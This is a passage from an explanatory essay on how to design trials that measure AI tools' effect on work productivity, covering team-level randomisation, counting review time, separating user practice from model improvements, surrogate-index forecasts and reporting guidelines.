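The 12% would include everything that six months of access had changed, such as a team's review procedures, so it wouldn't show how much individuals had learned. The design also depends on the company giving up control of the order in which teams get the tool. If managers give it to their keenest teams first, the selection effect returns. Teams still waiting for the tool may pay for their own subscriptions or put off work that suits AI until they get it.

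### Whole teams and finished work

Randomising individuals misses gains that need everyone to have the tool, such as replacing a meeting with automatic summaries. AI users can also affect their colleagues' results by sharing AI output or filling the same reviewer's queue. If researchers assign whole teams instead, most of these effects stay within the team, and the trial estimates what happens when a team adopts AI together.

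A trial of teams needs more people, because members of a team tend to do well or badly together. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the size of each team and c is the correlation between teammates' results. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 200 people provide about as much information as 105 who work independently. Refusals may also get worse. METR expects that assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks but would make more of them decline to take part. A whole team might be harder still to persuade.

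Researchers also have to choose what to count. Suppose ten changes to a program take four hours each to write without AI and one hour each to review, and reviewers accept nine. With AI, the ten changes take two hours each to write and an hour and a half each to review, and reviewers accept eight. Writing is twice as fast, but the total writing and review time per accepted change falls only from 5.6 hours (50 ÷ 9) to 4.4 hours (35 ÷ 8), a speedup of 1.27 times.

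Even a one-day session could measure this. Its organisers could send the results to reviewers who don't know which group produced them, add the reviewers' hours to the authors', and count only the work that passes. This would mostly require extra time from reviewers. It would catch quality problems that timing alone misses, but not queues or mistakes that surface months later. In a long trial, researchers should also keep the standard of review constant, or a company that starts approving everything will appear more productive.

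### Separating practice from better models

Researchers can measure practice and model quality in one experiment by testing new and practised users on an old and a new model. In this invented example, the figures are speed-ups over working without AI:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Practised users | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Practice multiplies the speed-up by 1.3 with the old model, and the new model multiplies it by 1.5 for users without practice. If these effects were independent, practised users of the new model would have a speed-up of 1.3 × 1.5, or 1.95. Their speed-up is 2.2, so combining practice with the new model multiplies it by a further 2.2 ÷ 1.95, or about 1.13. Practised users might, for example, have learned to write the detailed instructions that the new model needs for longer tasks.

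An ordinary session comparing the two models with new users would show a gain of 1.5. For practised users the gain is 2.2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.69, so the cancellation argument is off here by the same factor of 1.13. A study that followed people from their first day with the old model until they were practised with the new one would show only the combined gain of 2.2, with no way to separate the effect of practice from that of the new model.

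The design also works if nobody will agree to work without AI. For a task that takes 120 minutes unaided, the four groups would take 120, 92, 80 and 55 minutes. Researchers can calculate all three factors from those four times without knowing the unaided time.

Researchers need to randomise who practises, because people who already use AI a lot differ from those who don't. They also have to choose which model people practise on. Having people practise on the model they will be tested with measures how much that model speeds up practised users, while having them practise on the old model and then switch to the new one measures how much of their learning carries over.

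The difficulty is sample size. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing how two factors interact takes about four times as many people as testing an effect of the same size from either factor alone. In this example, the interaction is also much smaller than the other effects. If 20 people were enough to detect the new model's average effect, detecting the effect of practice equally reliably would take about 40, and detecting the extra 1.13 would take about 1,200. An affordable experiment could therefore show whether practice matters, but probably not whether it matters more with newer models. Having each person do several tasks would lower these numbers, but testing the interaction would still take many more people than testing the other effects.

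### Predicting a year's results from the first month

Economists have a method for estimating long-term effects without waiting for them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome. Researchers first use existing records to learn how the early measurements predict the outcome. They then run a short experiment, use that relationship to predict each participant's outcome, and compare the average prediction for people with and without the treatment.

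Suppose a software company's old records show that each extra change accepted in a team's first month is associated with 0.5 more finished features over the year, and each extra hour of review per change with 0.8 fewer. In a one-month trial, AI adds six accepted changes and one hour of review per change. The predicted effect on the year's output is 6 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8, or 2.2 extra features.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Results from the first year and a half gave an estimate close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate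 index matched the effect on 18 months of revenue using only about a month of data.

The method relies on three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The link between early measurements and the long-term outcome must be the same in the old records as in the experiment. Above all, the treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the early measurements (the surrogacy assumption). Researchers can't test surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because the experiment lacks the long-term outcome and the records don't show who received the treatment.

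AI assistance probably violates the surrogacy assumption. People who keep using the tool after the first month may keep learning, lose unaided skills or reorganise their work, and the early measurements may not capture these changes. The second assumption is doubtful too. Before AI, a team that opened more pull requests had probably finished more work. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the number of pull requests far more than the number of finished tasks, so an index based on older records would have predicted too large a gain. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses a further problem: unrecorded traits that affect both the early measurements and the outcome. A motivated team, for instance, may open more pull requests and finish more work without the first causing the second.

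Technology companies have long experience predicting long-term effects from short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects seldom change direction between a short experiment and a long one, but often change size. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. At Pinterest, however, a new kind of notification badge at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, and the increase later fell to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and one year.

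These results support using short trials to decide whether a change helps, but not to forecast how much it helps. They also apply only loosely to AI assistance. Most of the experiments changed a small part of a website, and participants warned that early results are less reliable for a new product or a radical change. A two-week test is also much longer than an eight-hour session. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking predictions made from short ones.

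### What a trial should report

Researchers can't combine the results of trials that each leave out different details. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out 33 guidelines and a one-sentence template for stating a result. The template includes the participants and their task, the AI access they were assigned, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period, and ends with where the result might not apply.

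In METR's pilot, participants worked on speeding up one fine-tuning script within a single eight-hour trial. The pilot found that assignment to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6 cut the working time needed to reach a given result from eight hours to about 4.4 (interval omitted). Stating the task and trial length makes this result hard to exaggerate. Applying it to practised users, other tasks or a whole laboratory would require more evidence.

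Several of the guidelines apply to the dispute about short sessions. Researchers should fix and report the exact model version, record people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, and track how much each person uses the tool. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the AI. Trials should also look for harms such as loss of skill. It would help to go beyond the guidelines and report results separately for each task or hour, so readers can see whether people were still improving when the trial ended.

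The guidelines' recommended threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects is more debatable. It means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed less than once in 200 trials, whereas the usual threshold is once in 20. For the same chance of detecting a real effect, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. This threshold makes sense for claims about productivity, where a false alarm may mislead companies for years. But in a test of whether AI helps people make weapons, missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm. Nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.

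### Results that would count against each view

Sessions may understate AI's benefit because users lack practice. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some people to 100 hours of varied work with agents, then compare their speed with that of beginners using the same model. If the practised group were no faster, and the trial were large enough to rule out a learning factor above about 1.1, the case for this explanation would be much weaker, and beginners' results would be a good guide to what practised users of that model can do.

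Measuring how much work whole teams finish would test the view that sessions overstate AI's benefit because other work stays slow. Suppose sessions find that AI doubles the speed of coding, which takes up half of a team's time. Under Amdahl's law, the team's total output could then rise by a factor of at most 1.33. Even if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (σ) were 2, the factor would be only 1.5. If teams randomly given AI finished 1.8 times as much accepted work per hour, with reviews as strict as before, then either the other steps had sped up too or they had never held the team back much. In both cases, the sessions' figure of 2 would have been closer to the truth than the bottleneck argument predicts.

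The view that large gains will follow reorganisation is the hardest to test, because its supporters can always respond to a disappointing result by asking for more time. To make it testable, they would have to name a date and a size of gain in advance. A company with many similar branches could then give every branch the same AI tools and have a randomly chosen half redesign their work around the tools. If the redesigned branches were still no more productive than the others after three years, counting the cost of the redesign, that would be strong evidence against the view for that kind of work. It would be weaker evidence about other industries, or about redesigns that nobody had yet thought of.
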